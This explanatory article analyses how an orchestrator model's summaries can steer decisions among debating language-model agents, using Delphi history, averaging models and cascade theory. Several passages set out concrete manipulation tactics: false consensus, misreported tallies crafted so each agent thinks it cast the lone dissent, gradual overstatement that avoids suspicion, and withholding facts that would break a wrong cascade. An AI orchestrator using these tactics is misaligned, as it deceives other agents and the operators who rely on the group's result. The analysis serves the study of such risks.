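# How an orchestrator's summaries can bias group decisions among language model agents

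## How a summary enters a group's deliberation

In a multi-agent deliberation, several AI agents work on the same question, learn something about one another's answers, and revise their own before the system produces a final result. Each agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with its own instructions and record of the conversation. Researchers often call this procedure multi-agent debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 papers, uses that name only where two or more agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This definition excludes a single model that checks its own work and a system in which each agent does a different part of the job and passes it on.

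In many systems, a separate model called the orchestrator runs the discussion. It collects the agents' answers, condenses them into a summary, and sends the summary back before the agents answer again. The agents then know the rest of the group only through the orchestrator's text. A slanted summary may lead the group to a different decision than an accurate one would have, even though every agent still decides for itself. People ran groups of human experts in much the same way decades before language models existed, so some of the evidence on how far a summary can shift an outcome predates these systems.

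### One round, step by step

Suppose a software company asks five agents whether to release an update on Friday or delay it. Each agent receives the same test reports and writes an answer with its reasons before seeing the others' answers. The orchestrator collects the five answers, writes a summary, and sends the same text to all five agents. The summary might give the number of agents on each side and their main arguments. In the next round, each agent reads the summary alongside its own earlier answer and answers again, keeping or changing its position.

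The system repeats this cycle for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. A rule then combines the final answers into one result. For a choice between options, the rule is often a majority vote. For a numerical estimate, it is usually the mean or the median (the middle value when the estimates are sorted). In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) run this cycle with language models as both the panel and the mediator that writes the summary.

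### What the agents read, and who decides

In most designs in the research literature, agents read each other's full answers word for word instead of a summary. Motger and colleagues found verbatim exchange in 86.1% of the 151 distinct debate designs they extracted from their 141 papers. No intermediary rewrites what an agent wrote in these designs, but agents can still influence one another unevenly. When they speak in turn, early contributions can anchor later ones.

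In 10.6% of the designs, the system shortens messages before passing them on. When an orchestrator does the shortening and the agents see nothing else, everything they know about the group's discussion comes from the orchestrator's wording, though their own final answers still determine the result.

In a different arrangement, one model reads the discussion and decides, treating the other agents' answers only as advice. Motger and colleagues call this role the judge and found one in 38.4% of designs. They also found a summariser in 21.9%, about twice the share of designs in which agents exchange shortened messages. Many summarisers probably write for a judge or for the record rather than for the debating agents, which would explain the difference.

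These roles overlap in practice, and in some systems a single agent directs, summarises and judges the discussion. The review's searches ended in July 2025 and covered research papers, so its percentages are a poor guide to what companies now run.

### The Delphi method

The summary-only arrangement comes from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed in the early 1950s during a project for the US Air Force. In the first application, described in *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, on how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest by the end. The work stayed out of the open literature for about a decade, until *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method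 to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described a series of questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback".

Norman Dalkey, the RAND researcher who did most to test the method, gave it three defining features in *The Delphi Method* (1969), each addressing a known fault of committees. Participants answer anonymously, which reduces the pull of dominant individuals. Studies had found that the person who talked most swayed the group, and that talking a lot had little to do with knowing a lot. Participants also receive controlled feedback, a summary of the previous round, which cuts out "noise", Dalkey's word for talk that serves personal or group interests and doesn't help with the problem. The group's answer is a statistic of the individual answers, typically the median, which eases the pressure to conform because nobody has to give in for the group to have a result.

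The Delphi method removed the dominant speaker by routing communication through the organisers. Dalkey (1967) wrote in *Delphi* that, apart from the private answers, all interaction between respondents passed through formal channels that the experimenters controlled. But a participant who reads the group's median still learns where most people stand. Participants can therefore still conform, in the sense of changing an answer because others hold a different one and not because of a new reason, even with no one in the room to exert pressure.

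The organisers' freedom depended on what they fed back to the experts. Brown describes a four-round exercise in which experts estimate the world's population in the year 2000. After the first questionnaire, they receive only the median and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the estimates). Later they also receive a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates, and after that a summary of the counter-arguments, with a description of majority and minority opinion on birth and death rates. Anyone who has the estimates can check the median by recomputing it, but a summary of the main reasons for low estimates can't be checked this way, because someone has to choose which reasons are the main ones. Orchestrators in language model systems mostly write prose summaries of this kind.

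Dalkey warned that Delphi procedures were open to misuse and that "much depends on the standards of the individual or group conducting the exercises". The handbook *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) lists common reasons why an exercise fails: organisers impose their own view of the problem, summarise badly, or leave disagreement unexplored, so that discouraged dissenters drop out and an artificial consensus appears. Linstone and Turoff worried less about deliberate misrepresentation, which they thought was more likely to come to light in a Delphi summary than in an ordinary study report.

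That reassurance is limited because a participant in an anonymous exercise can check the summary only against their own answer. A dissenter may notice that their position is missing, but members of the majority can't, because they never saw the dissenter's answer. Experimenters have since sent panels falsified Delphi feedback to see how far people would follow it.

Linstone and Turoff described a "real-time Delphi" in which a computer largely replaced the organising team, compiling results with a program fixed in advance. An orchestrator built on a language model writes new text each time and can word it as freely as a human organiser could.

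### Why designers of model systems want a summary

Cost is the more pressing motive today. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Operators pay for computing by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once, its context window. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, work out what happens when every agent rereads the full history. Let there be K agents and R rounds, and let an average answer be L tokens long. At round r, each of the K agents reads K(r − 1) earlier answers. Added up over all rounds, the reading comes to

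K² × L × R(R − 1) / 2 tokens.

Over five rounds, three agents thus read the equivalent of 90 answers, and six agents read 360. A fixed-length summary stops this growth because each agent reads one short text per round and only the orchestrator reads everything.

Wu and colleagues compared full and summarised histories on school mathematics problems, using three agents and five rounds. Full histories took 59.2 thousand tokens and summarised ones 18.0 thousand, or 69.6% fewer. By the fifth round the full history no longer fitted into the context window and the researchers had to cut it, so agents may not be able to read everything even without a summariser. They also warn that repeated summarising compounds the loss of information, since each new summary builds on what the last one kept.

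Dalkey's worry about dominant speakers also has a counterpart among agents. An agent that writes three pages takes up more of a shared transcript than one that writes three lines, but an orchestrator can give both the same space in its summary.

### Steering, and three quantities for describing it

A faithful summary reports each position, its share of support and its main reasons as the agents gave them. If four of five agents give the same wrong answer, a faithful summary reports that majority and may well persuade the fifth agent to join it. Any exchange of views involves this kind of influence. Steering refers only to a change in the group's outcome caused by the difference between the orchestrator's summary and a faithful one, whether or not anyone intended it.

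Summary bias, written b, is the gap between what the summary reports as the group's view and what that view was:

b = reported view − actual view.

The "view" can be a share of votes or an average estimate, as long as both terms use the same measure.

Reliance weight, written λ (the Greek letter lambda), is the weight from 0 to 1 that an agent gives the summary when it revises its answer. For a numerical estimate,

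new answer = (1 − λ) × old answer + λ × reported view.

If an agent with a λ of 0.5 put the chance of a failed release at 30% and read that the group put it at 60%, it would move its estimate to 45%. With a λ of 0 it would ignore the summary, and with a λ of 1 it would adopt the reported figure.

Displacement, written d, is the difference between the outcome the group reaches after reading the summary the orchestrator sent and the outcome it would have reached after reading a faithful one. It is the quantity of most interest and the hardest to observe, because only one of the two outcomes happens. A human panel cannot forget what it has read, but with model agents an investigator can restore the saved state of the discussion and run the round again with a different summary, which is called a replay. Models often answer differently from one run to the next, so a reliable estimate of d requires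 many replays.

Steering also differs from the power to decide. An orchestrator that makes the final decision alone can announce "release" after all five agents have chosen delay, without slanting a summary. To steer, it has to change the agents' answers, and any agent may hold out. Comparing the announced decision with the agents' last answers exposes overruling but not successful steering, because steered agents have changed their answers to match. When one model both summarises and decides, an investigator therefore needs a record of the agents' own final answers to tell which power produced the decision.

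### How a summary can be slanted

The ways of slanting a summary range from plain falsehood to arrangements of true statements.

- The orchestrator can omit a position, or keep the position and drop the best reason for it.
- It can misreport support, by giving a wrong count or by writing "most" where the agents split almost evenly.
- It can pick a convenient statistic. If three agents put the chance of success at 80% and two put it at 30%, the median is 80% and the mean is 60%. Both figures are true. But if the system's final rule takes the mean, then the mean is the group's view, and a summary that offers 80% in its place has a b of 20 percentage points.
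- It can choose the order, putting one side's case first and the other's at the end of a long paragraph.
- Wording can favour a side as well. One argument "shows" something while the opposing agents merely "worry", although both sides wrote with equal confidence.
- Finally, the orchestrator can announce a consensus that does not exist, which gives the remaining dissenters a reason to think the matter closed.

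An orchestrator can distort a summary without any motive, because shortening a text means leaving things out, and a position with one supporter is easy to leave out. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, observe that human facilitators necessarily stand between the panel and its own views, so their framing and judgment affect what the panel gets back. They add that a purely numerical definition of consensus can suppress dissent. An operator who wants a particular result can produce the same distortions on purpose by instructing the orchestrator to favour one side. The text alone often won't show whether a distortion was deliberate, so the definition of steering leaves out intention.

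### Five agents and three summaries

In the example of the company with the update, three of the five agents favour release after the first round because the update passed its tests. The other two favour delay because it sometimes erases users' saved settings. Actual support for release is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. The table gives a faithful summary and two slanted ones.

| Summary sent to the agents | Reported support for release | b |
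|---|---|---|
| Three agents favour release because the tests passed; two favour delay because the update sometimes erases saved settings. | 0.6 | 0 |
| The agents agree on release, since the tests passed. | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Two agents favour release; three favour delay because the update sometimes erases saved settings. | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Suppose nobody changes sides after the faithful summary, so release wins by three votes to two. The false consensus has the largest bias, but it exaggerates a majority that was already winning. Even if both dissenters switch to release, the company still releases on Friday, so d is +0.4 if the outcome is the share of votes for release and zero if the outcome is the decision. The reversed count has half the bias but can change the decision. If it persuades one supporter of release to switch, the share falls by only 0.2, but delay wins.

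A fourth summary could correctly report the three-to-two split but omit the erased settings. Its b would be zero, because b as computed here reflects only the reported split. The summary would still be unfaithful, and an agent that would have switched to delay if told of the fault would not find out about it.

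## What averaging models predict about the size of the shift

If the group's answer is a number and every agent revises by averaging, b and λ are enough to calculate d. Statisticians and sociologists worked out the mathematics of repeated averaging for human groups. Their formulas give very different results depending on whether agents keep returning to their first estimate or start each round from their latest one.

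### Two rules for revising an estimate

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simpler rule in 1974. In the DeGroot model, each agent replaces its estimate every round with a weighted average of the estimates it can see, including its own. The weights are fixed, nonnegative, and add up to 1. The rule gives no separate weight to an agent's first answer, which affects later rounds only through its influence on the current estimates.

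In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, each agent is anchored, meaning that it gives weight to its own first, independent answer in every round, however long the discussion lasts. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes each agent as having an innate opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that responds to its neighbours.

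Suppose the agents read nothing except a summary that reports the group's mean, and they all have the same λ. Let x(t) be one agent's estimate after t summaries and m(t) the mean of all the estimates. After a faithful summary, an unanchored agent moves to

x(t+1) = (1 − λ) x(t) + λ m(t),

and an anchored agent moves to

x(t+1) = (1 − λ) x(0) + λ m(t).

Averaging either equation over the whole group shows that the mean stays at m(0). Rounds with faithful summaries bring the agents closer together without improving the group's average, which fits the experimental finding that voting accounts for most of the gain from debate between models. If some agents have a smaller λ than others, the mean drifts toward their answers even when the summaries are faithful, and d is then the movement beyond that drift.

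### A summary that adds the same amount every time

Now let the orchestrator report m(t) + b instead of m(t). For unanchored agents the mean rises by λb in every round, so after T summaries

d = λbT.

Nothing stops this growth except the end of the scale.

With anchored agents, the first summary also moves the mean by λb. But only a fraction λ of that shift carries over into the next round, because the agents return to their first answers for the rest. The second summary therefore adds λ²b, the third adds λ³b, and the total is

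d = bλ(1 − λ^T) / (1 − λ),

which approaches λb/(1 − λ) as the rounds continue. The table shows the displacement for a b of 10 percentage points, in an estimate of the chance that a software release fails.

| Agents | λ | d after 1 summary | d after 3 summaries | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored | 0.3 | 3 | 9 | none |
| Unanchored | 0.8 | 8 | 24 | none |
| Anchored | 0.3 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
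| Anchored | 0.8 | 8 | 19.5 | 40 |

Anchoring makes no difference in the first round, when an agent's first answer is also its latest. Three summaries bring an anchored group almost to its limit at a λ of 0.3, but only about halfway at 0.8. The limit exceeds b whenever λ is above 0.5. At a λ of 0.8, an orchestrator that overstates the group's view by 10 points in each summary can eventually move the group by 40.

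### A summary that always reports the same figure

An operator who wants a particular result might instead have every summary report a fixed target, whatever the agents wrote. Suppose the group starts at 40% and each summary reports the group's view as 70%. Unanchored agents close a fraction λ of the remaining distance each round, so after three summaries they are at 59.7% if λ is 0.3 and 69.8% if λ is 0.8. Given enough rounds, they converge on the target for any λ above zero.

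Anchored agents move λ times the original distance in the first round, to 49% or 64%, and stay there. Repeating the same figure has no further effect on them.

An orchestrator can therefore move the group further by slightly exaggerating its current mean each round than by repeating a fixed figure. With anchored agents and a λ of 0.8, repeating a figure 10 points above the starting mean moves the group by 8 points, while overstating the current mean by 10 points each round moves it by 19.5 points after three rounds and eventually by 40. To move the group 40 points with a fixed figure, the orchestrator would have to report one 50 points above the starting mean, which any agent near the middle of the group might find suspicious.

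### Agreement and accuracy

The size of b does not affect the distance between two agents. All agents read the same summary, so subtracting one agent's equation from another's removes both the mean and b. The distance between two unanchored agents shrinks by the factor 1 − λ every round. For anchored agents, it shrinks by that factor once and then stays constant.

If unanchored agents start with estimates from 20% to 60%, with a λ of 0.8 and a b of 10, then after three summaries their estimates lie within about a third of a point of one another, and their mean has moved by 24 points. Faithful summaries would have produced the same spread around a different number. The first Delphi panel's estimates also converged, but that alone is not evidence that the experts came closer to the truth.

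In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied groups of people who average their neighbours' opinions. They proved that whether such a group arrives at the truth depends on how the network distributes influence, not on how quickly the group approaches consensus.

### The influence of a central source

In a connected DeGroot network where every agent gives some weight to others, the agents normally converge on the same weighted average of their first answers. An agent's weight in that average is its influence. If the agents make independent errors and influence is widely spread, the errors largely cancel. If one agent keeps a fifth of the influence, a fifth of its error stays in the result, however large the group is. Golub and Jackson showed that, as a society grows, its members' opinions approach the truth when the weight of the most influential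 member shrinks toward zero, and not otherwise.

An orchestrator that only passes on the mean has no influence in this sense, since it adds no opinion. If it slants the mean, its influence does not vanish as the group grows, because the number of agents appears in none of the formulas for d. Adding agents averages out their individual errors but does not change the effect of b.

If a summary includes even a little of the orchestrator's own view, that view can dominate in the long run. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) shows that if exactly one member of a connected DeGroot network never changes its opinion, everyone else eventually adopts that opinion. Suppose an orchestrator's summary is 90% the group's mean and 10% its own fixed view. With a λ of 0.8, unanchored agents close 8% of the remaining gap to that view each round,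 which amounts to 22% of the original gap after three rounds and 81% after twenty. Anchored agents with the same λ never close more than 29% of the original gap.

Repetition adds to the effect. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled people who don't account for possible repetition in the information they hear. In such a group, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate. Agents under an orchestrator can easily make the same mistake. The second summary describes answers that the first has already changed, so an agent that treats it as fresh evidence counts the first summary's slant twice.

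In the formulas, this error more than doubles the shift when b is 10 and λ is 0.8. Agents that treated the later summaries as repeats would revise only once, moving by 8 points. Agents that count all three summaries as new move by 19.5 points if they are anchored and 24 if they are not. In practice, a later summary may also contain arguments that an agent hasn't seen, and an agent that ignored it altogether would miss them.

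### How well averaging describes language models

Tests on model agents support the prediction about agreement much better than the prediction about where the group ends up. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran discussions of up to 80 rounds among 20 agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. Disagreement fell exponentially, at close to the rate the DeGroot model implies. But the DeGroot model correctly predicted whether agents would finish for, neutral or against 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, largely regardless of where they started.

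A model's existing opinion on the topic seems to account for much of how a group's average opinion moves. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted several averaging rules to discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among groups of 30 agents, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The fitted weight on an agent's assigned first opinion never exceeded 0.04, so the agents were hardly anchored to those opinions. But adding a pull toward one opinion shared by all copies of a model reduced the error in predicting the group's mean by up to 88%.

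For steering, such a pull works much like an anchor, because it doesn't move with the summary. In the long run,

d = b × (weight on others' views) / (weight on fixed opinions),

where the fixed opinions are the agent's first answer and the model's own. With the weights that Probine and colleagues fitted for gun control, this comes to roughly 0.01b for Llama 3.1 and 0.95b for Gemma 3. These are rough figures: the agents read one another's posts and not a summary, the prompts kept reminding them of their assigned stance, and part of the apparent pull may come from the way software scored the posts.

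The result is very different when models have no opinion on the topic. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss for 20 rounds what kind of person "Noah" is, a question about nobody in particular. They fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model and found that the share of each revision not tied to the first answer, which corresponds to λ, averaged between 0.82 and 0.98 depending on the language model. For GPT-4o mini, which was at the lower end, the long-run displacement would be about 3.4 times b, after accounting for the weight agents gave their own latest answers. The prompt told agents to combine others' messages with their own opinions, which probably raised these figures.

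A company's decision about a software update probably resembles the question about Noah more than the one about gun control, since no model has a settled answer to it beforehand. If so, slanted summaries can shift a group's answers most when the agents are deliberating about facts particular to one organisation. Measured rates of revision also vary widely with the model and the task, so a λ fitted in one study is unreliable for predicting the shift in another system.

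*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a difference between anchored and unanchored agents. It updates each agent's belief with a numerical rule equivalent to a Friedkin–Johnsen step, while language models carry the opinions between agents as text. The text distorted the opinions in ways that differed by model. GPT models pushed both sides toward the extremes, Llama-4-Scout shifted everything downward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the negative side. On the same models, these distortions moved pliable agents far and anchored agents only a little.

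### Hidden anchors

An agent's anchor may also differ from its first answer. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that groups sometimes became more confident in a diagnosis than any member had been at the start. In one run, the agents' probability for COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models can't produce this result, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it.

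Three agents received a list of symptoms, and each named the five diseases it considered most likely, with probabilities. Over five further rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour. Each of three models was tested on ten cases, three times per case, for a total of 90 runs. The largest probability for the correct disease exceeded the highest initial estimate by more than 0.10 in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

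To explain the excess, Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent a hidden anchor, a fixed belief that may differ from its first answer:

new answer = old answer + α × (neighbour's answer − old answer) + β × (hidden anchor − old answer).

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β is the strength of the anchor's. The researchers estimated both, and the anchor itself, from two repetitions of a case, then used the estimates to predict the third. For Llama, the rule explained 44% of the variation in the agents' revisions, against about 5% for ordinary averaging. For Qwen, it did no better overall than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. Hidden anchors are therefore well supported for only one of the three models, on one kind of task. The researchers also inferred the anchors from the agents' answers and did not examine the models' internals.

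If such anchors exist, they make steering harder to measure. Under plain averaging with equal λ, faithful summaries leave the mean where it began, so an investigator could count any movement of the mean as displacement. But a group with hidden anchors moves toward them regardless of what the orchestrator writes. To separate that movement from the effect of a slant, the investigator has to compare the result with what happens under a faithful summary, as in a replay.

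### Limited attention

The averaging models assume that an agent takes in everything it can see. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and lets each agent's attention concentrate on the most prominent sources. It measures how evenly influence is spread by the effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared influence weights. If 24 agents have equal influence, the effective sample size is 24. If one of them has half the influence and the other 23 share the rest equally, it falls to about 3.8. When attention is narrow enough and nearly every agent ranks the same source highest, the effective sample size can't exceed 8, however many agents take part.

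The researchers tested the idea on groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents. In HiddenBench, 24 agents each hold a different clue and must pool them. In the party game Werewolf, 16 agents try to identify a hidden adversary. When a confident but mistaken or deceptive agent held the most prominent position, widening attention raised accuracy by 64 percentage points in HiddenBench and 61 in Werewolf. In a separate test that used numerical estimates and anchored agents, the theory's predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates.

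The software narrowed each agent's attention by choosing which peers' messages the agent would read. The experiments therefore show the effects of a system deciding whose views models see, more than how models divide their own attention. This makes them more relevant to orchestrators, which make the same choice when they write a summary. Liu and colleagues also tried a correction that lowers the weight of any source receiving more than its share of attention. Over several rounds, it raised accuracy in HiddenBench from 0.10 to 0.61. Such a correction can balance the agents' influence, but it would not fix a summary that misstates what they wrote.

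### A threshold for choices between options

When agents choose between two options, a small slant can have either almost no effect or a very large one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring particles tend to line up. Let m(t) now measure the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone chooses the first option to +1 if everyone chooses the second. Apart from random variation,

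m(t+1) = tanh[(c × k × m(t) + h) / τ].

In this formula, c is the strength of conformity, k is the number of other agents each agent sees, and h is the models' own lean toward an option. The temperature τ controls how random a model's choice of words is. The function tanh is steep near zero and levels off toward −1 and +1. Once ck/τ rises above about 1, a group tends to settle on one side, even if it starts with only a slight lean.

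Suppose an evenly split group with no lean of its own receives one false summary reporting a 60–40 split, and only accurate summaries after that. If ck/τ is 0.5, support for the favoured option rises to 55% and then falls back toward half. If ck/τ is 2, support rises to 69%, then 82%, then 93%, and settles near 98%, because each accurate summary reports the majority that the false one created and so increases it further. Cascade theory predicts a similar tipping point for agents that choose one after another.

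Okawa tested eleven models on tasks without a correct answer, such as choosing between two symbols or assigning a job to Jane or John, and found that this transition was gradual, as the theory predicts for small groups. In two more realistic tasks, groups of six to ten agents recommended investments or judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At a temperature of 0.1, a modest lean in the first round became a biased consensus within one or two more rounds. Higher temperatures and mixing different models made groups more resistant.

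The temperature results alone don't show that the agents were following one another, because a low temperature also makes a single model choose its preferred option more consistently. Identical agents with the same lean would therefore agree without any discussion. The growth of the bias between rounds is better evidence of influence. In the Jane-or-John task, however, the GPT models' fitted conformity strength was negative, so their agreement there may come more from a shared lean than from conformity.

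### Where text breaks the linear rule

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured single revisions directly, in 73,080 exchanges with eight small models. Each model saw a conversation in which it appeared to have stated its confidence in a claim, then learned a peer's figure and gave a new one. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new figures fell outside the range between its old figure and the peer's. Some of these shifts matched a drift that the models also showed without hearing from a peer, but 4% to 38% of revisions left the range in the opposite direction to that drift. When the two original figures were well apart, 5% to 24% of revisions moved away from the peer's figure, which corresponds to a negative λ.

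The models' own drift accumulated from round to round, as λb does for unanchored agents. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, groups of four of the eight models came to believe common myths, though no orchestrator had slanted anything. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model to study security in agent networks, acknowledges the related weakness that fixed weights leave out the effects of persuasion, verbosity and forceful rhetoric.

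Dhayalkar repeated the simulations with identical networks and starting opinions, changing only the phrasing of the messages. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents finished with an average confidence in the claim of 0.76 after neutral messages and 0.48 after assertive ones. Assertive wording left groups less confident than neutral wording did in seven of the eight models. The largest of these models has nine billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But if wording has a comparable effect in larger models, an orchestrator could report the group's mean exactly, with a b of zero, and still change the outcome.

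## What information cascade theory predicts

Averaging models take the reliance weight λ as given, while cascade theory derives it from how much an agent that only wants to be right should trust other agents' choices over its own evidence. Sometimes the agent should trust those choices completely. The result is an information cascade, in which agents follow the visible choices of others and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the standard model, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar one the same year. Neither model assumes that agents like conforming or are penalized for dissenting.

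### Why a lead of two is enough

Suppose the software company's agents announce their choices one after another, and release and delay are initially equally likely to be right. Each agent has a private signal, such as the result of a test it ran itself, which points to the right option with probability p. The signals are independent. Each agent sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

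By Bayes' rule, each signal for release multiplies the odds that release is right by p/(1 − p), and each signal for delay divides them by the same factor. If p is 0.7, the factor is 7/3. Opposite signals cancel, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

The first agent follows its own signal. If the second agent's signal disagrees with the first agent's choice, the odds are even, and in this version of the model it breaks the tie by following its own signal. The first two choices therefore reveal both signals. If both agents chose release, the third agent puts the odds for release at (7/3)², or 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. Its own signal for delay would reduce that only to 70%, so it chooses release whatever its signal. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third agent's choice and faces the same decision, as does every later agent. The hundredth agent sees 99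 votes for release, but those votes reflect only the first two agents' signals.

### The effect of one invented vote

Until a cascade starts, each choice matches the agent's signal. The right option's lead therefore rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability 1 − p. This is a random walk that stops at +2 or −2. Let w(k) be the probability of ending in a wrong cascade when the right option leads by k. Then w(2) = 0, w(−2) = 1, and in between

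w(k) = p × w(k + 1) + (1 − p) × w(k − 1).

Starting from zero, the solution is

w(0) = (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²] = 0.09 / 0.58,

or about 16% when p is 0.7. Taking the agents in pairs gives the same result. Two right signals have a probability of 0.49 and two wrong ones 0.09. A split pair leaves the lead at zero, and the next pair starts afresh.

If the orchestrator announces a fabricated vote for the wrong option before any agent answers, and the agents believe it, the walk starts at −1. A wrong first signal (probability 0.3) then starts a wrong cascade immediately. A right one returns the lead to zero, where the chance of a wrong cascade is 0.155. The total chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155, or about 41%.

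| Lead of the right option | Chance of a wrong cascade (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|
| +1 | 5% |
| 0 | 16% |
| −1 | 41% |
| −2 | 100% |

These figures depend on what agents do in a tie. If they toss a coin, as in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, the chance of a wrong cascade when no vote is invented rises from 16% to about 25%. In the experiments that Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, people followed their own signal in about 85% of ties. At that rate, the chance would be 19%.

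Adding agents doesn't make the group more accurate, because the late ones contribute no evidence. Agents answering in a queue of any length are right about 84% of the time, roughly as often as a majority vote among five agents who never see one another's answers. A majority of 25 such agents would be right 98% of the time. The order of answers also matters. If the first two signals favour release and the next two favour delay, everyone chooses release. Reversing the order makes everyone choose delay. An orchestrator that had access to the signals could therefore determine the group's choice by deciding who answers first, without misreporting anything.

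### How one piece of evidence can break a cascade

A cascade is easy to break, however many agents have joined it. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that public evidence slightly weaker than one agent's private signal can make agents use their own signals again.

In the version of the model used here, one public fact as strong as a private signal cuts the lead from two back to one. If the cascade was wrong and the fact is genuine, the group then reaches the right answer 59% of the time. If the cascade was right and an orchestrator invents a fact against it, the group ends up wrong only about 5% of the time, because most later signals are right. A dishonest orchestrator would therefore do better to withhold a fact that could break a wrong cascade than to invent one against a right cascade.

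### From a queue to a summary

An orchestrator that updates a tally while agents answer in turn can produce these cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that an agent who knows the difference between the two counts doesn't need to know the whole history. In most summarised deliberations, however, all the agents answer before any of them reads a summary, so their first answers are independent. If their signals are equally strong, an accurate total contains all the group's evidence, and a rational agent should join the majority. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the same benefit when the early agents in a queue can't see one another's choices.

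A false total can still change the result. Suppose the orchestrator always reports one vote for the right option as a vote for the wrong one, and the agents believe the figures. With p at 0.7, the group's chance of settling on the wrong option changes as follows.

| Number of agents | After a faithful total | After one vote is switched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 47% |
| 11 | 8% | 21% |
| 25 | 2% | 4% |

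One invented vote at the start of a queue does the same damage however many agents follow. In a simultaneous vote, an invented vote matters less as the group grows, because fewer decisions are close enough for one vote to reverse. But an orchestrator that writes the total can switch any number of votes. In a very large group, about 70% of the agents vote for the right option, so a summary bias smaller than 20 percentage points would almost never reverse the result, and a larger one almost always would.

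Each agent can check the orchestrator's report only against its memory of its own vote. Suppose all five agents choose delay and the orchestrator reports that four chose release and one chose delay. Each agent can believe that it cast the one vote for delay. If it trusts the figures, it puts the probability that release is right at 93% and switches. If the orchestrator had reported five votes for release, every agent would have known the report was false. Once all five have switched, the orchestrator can truthfully report a unanimous vote for release.

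Even honest totals can also mislead agents in later rounds. After a faithful report of three votes to two, a rational agent should be 70% confident in the majority's option. Every agent then joins the majority, so the next total is five to zero. This total contains no new evidence, so confidence should stay at 70%. An agent that mistook the five votes for five independent signals would be nearly 99% confident.

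The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues covers models of this mistake, in which agents underestimate how much others have already copied. In these models, a wrong consensus becomes more firmly held as it lasts, while in the original model it remains fragile. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) reports that people detect cascades from informants' speaking order and social status. A summary that gives only totals omits both clues.

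### Passing on reasons as well as counts

Reasons let an agent judge how much evidence supports each side of a vote. Suppose three agents favour release because they all read the same successful test report, and two favour delay because each found erased settings in a separate trial. If each finding is as strong as one signal, the evidence is two to one for delay, although the vote is three to two for release. A rational agent that sees the reasons would put the probability that delay is right at 70%, while an agent that sees only the count and treats the votes as independent would put it at 30%.

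If every agent in a long queue can see all the earlier signals, the group eventually reaches the right answer. But people seldom pass on all the reasons they have heard. The survey describes a version of the model in which each agent also learns the signal of the agent just before it. Wrong cascades still form in this version and can last forever. They also remain possible when an agent can ask its predecessor for its full reasoning but asking takes a little effort, because at some point the reasoning is no longer worth the effort and the agent just copies the choice. Operators of language model systems face a similar trade-off because longer explanations use more tokens.

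A summary of selected reasons can also mislead agents by leaving out how many findings support each side, which a count would show. If an orchestrator gives one reason for each side without the totals, four independent findings against one will look evenly balanced.

Agents reveal more of their evidence when asked for a probability instead of a vote. When they can choose from a continuous scale, even a small difference in evidence usually changes their answer, so others can learn from that answer and no cascade starts. Banerjee's model is an exception because its agents gain only from choosing the exact value, which gives them a reason to copy someone who may have found it.

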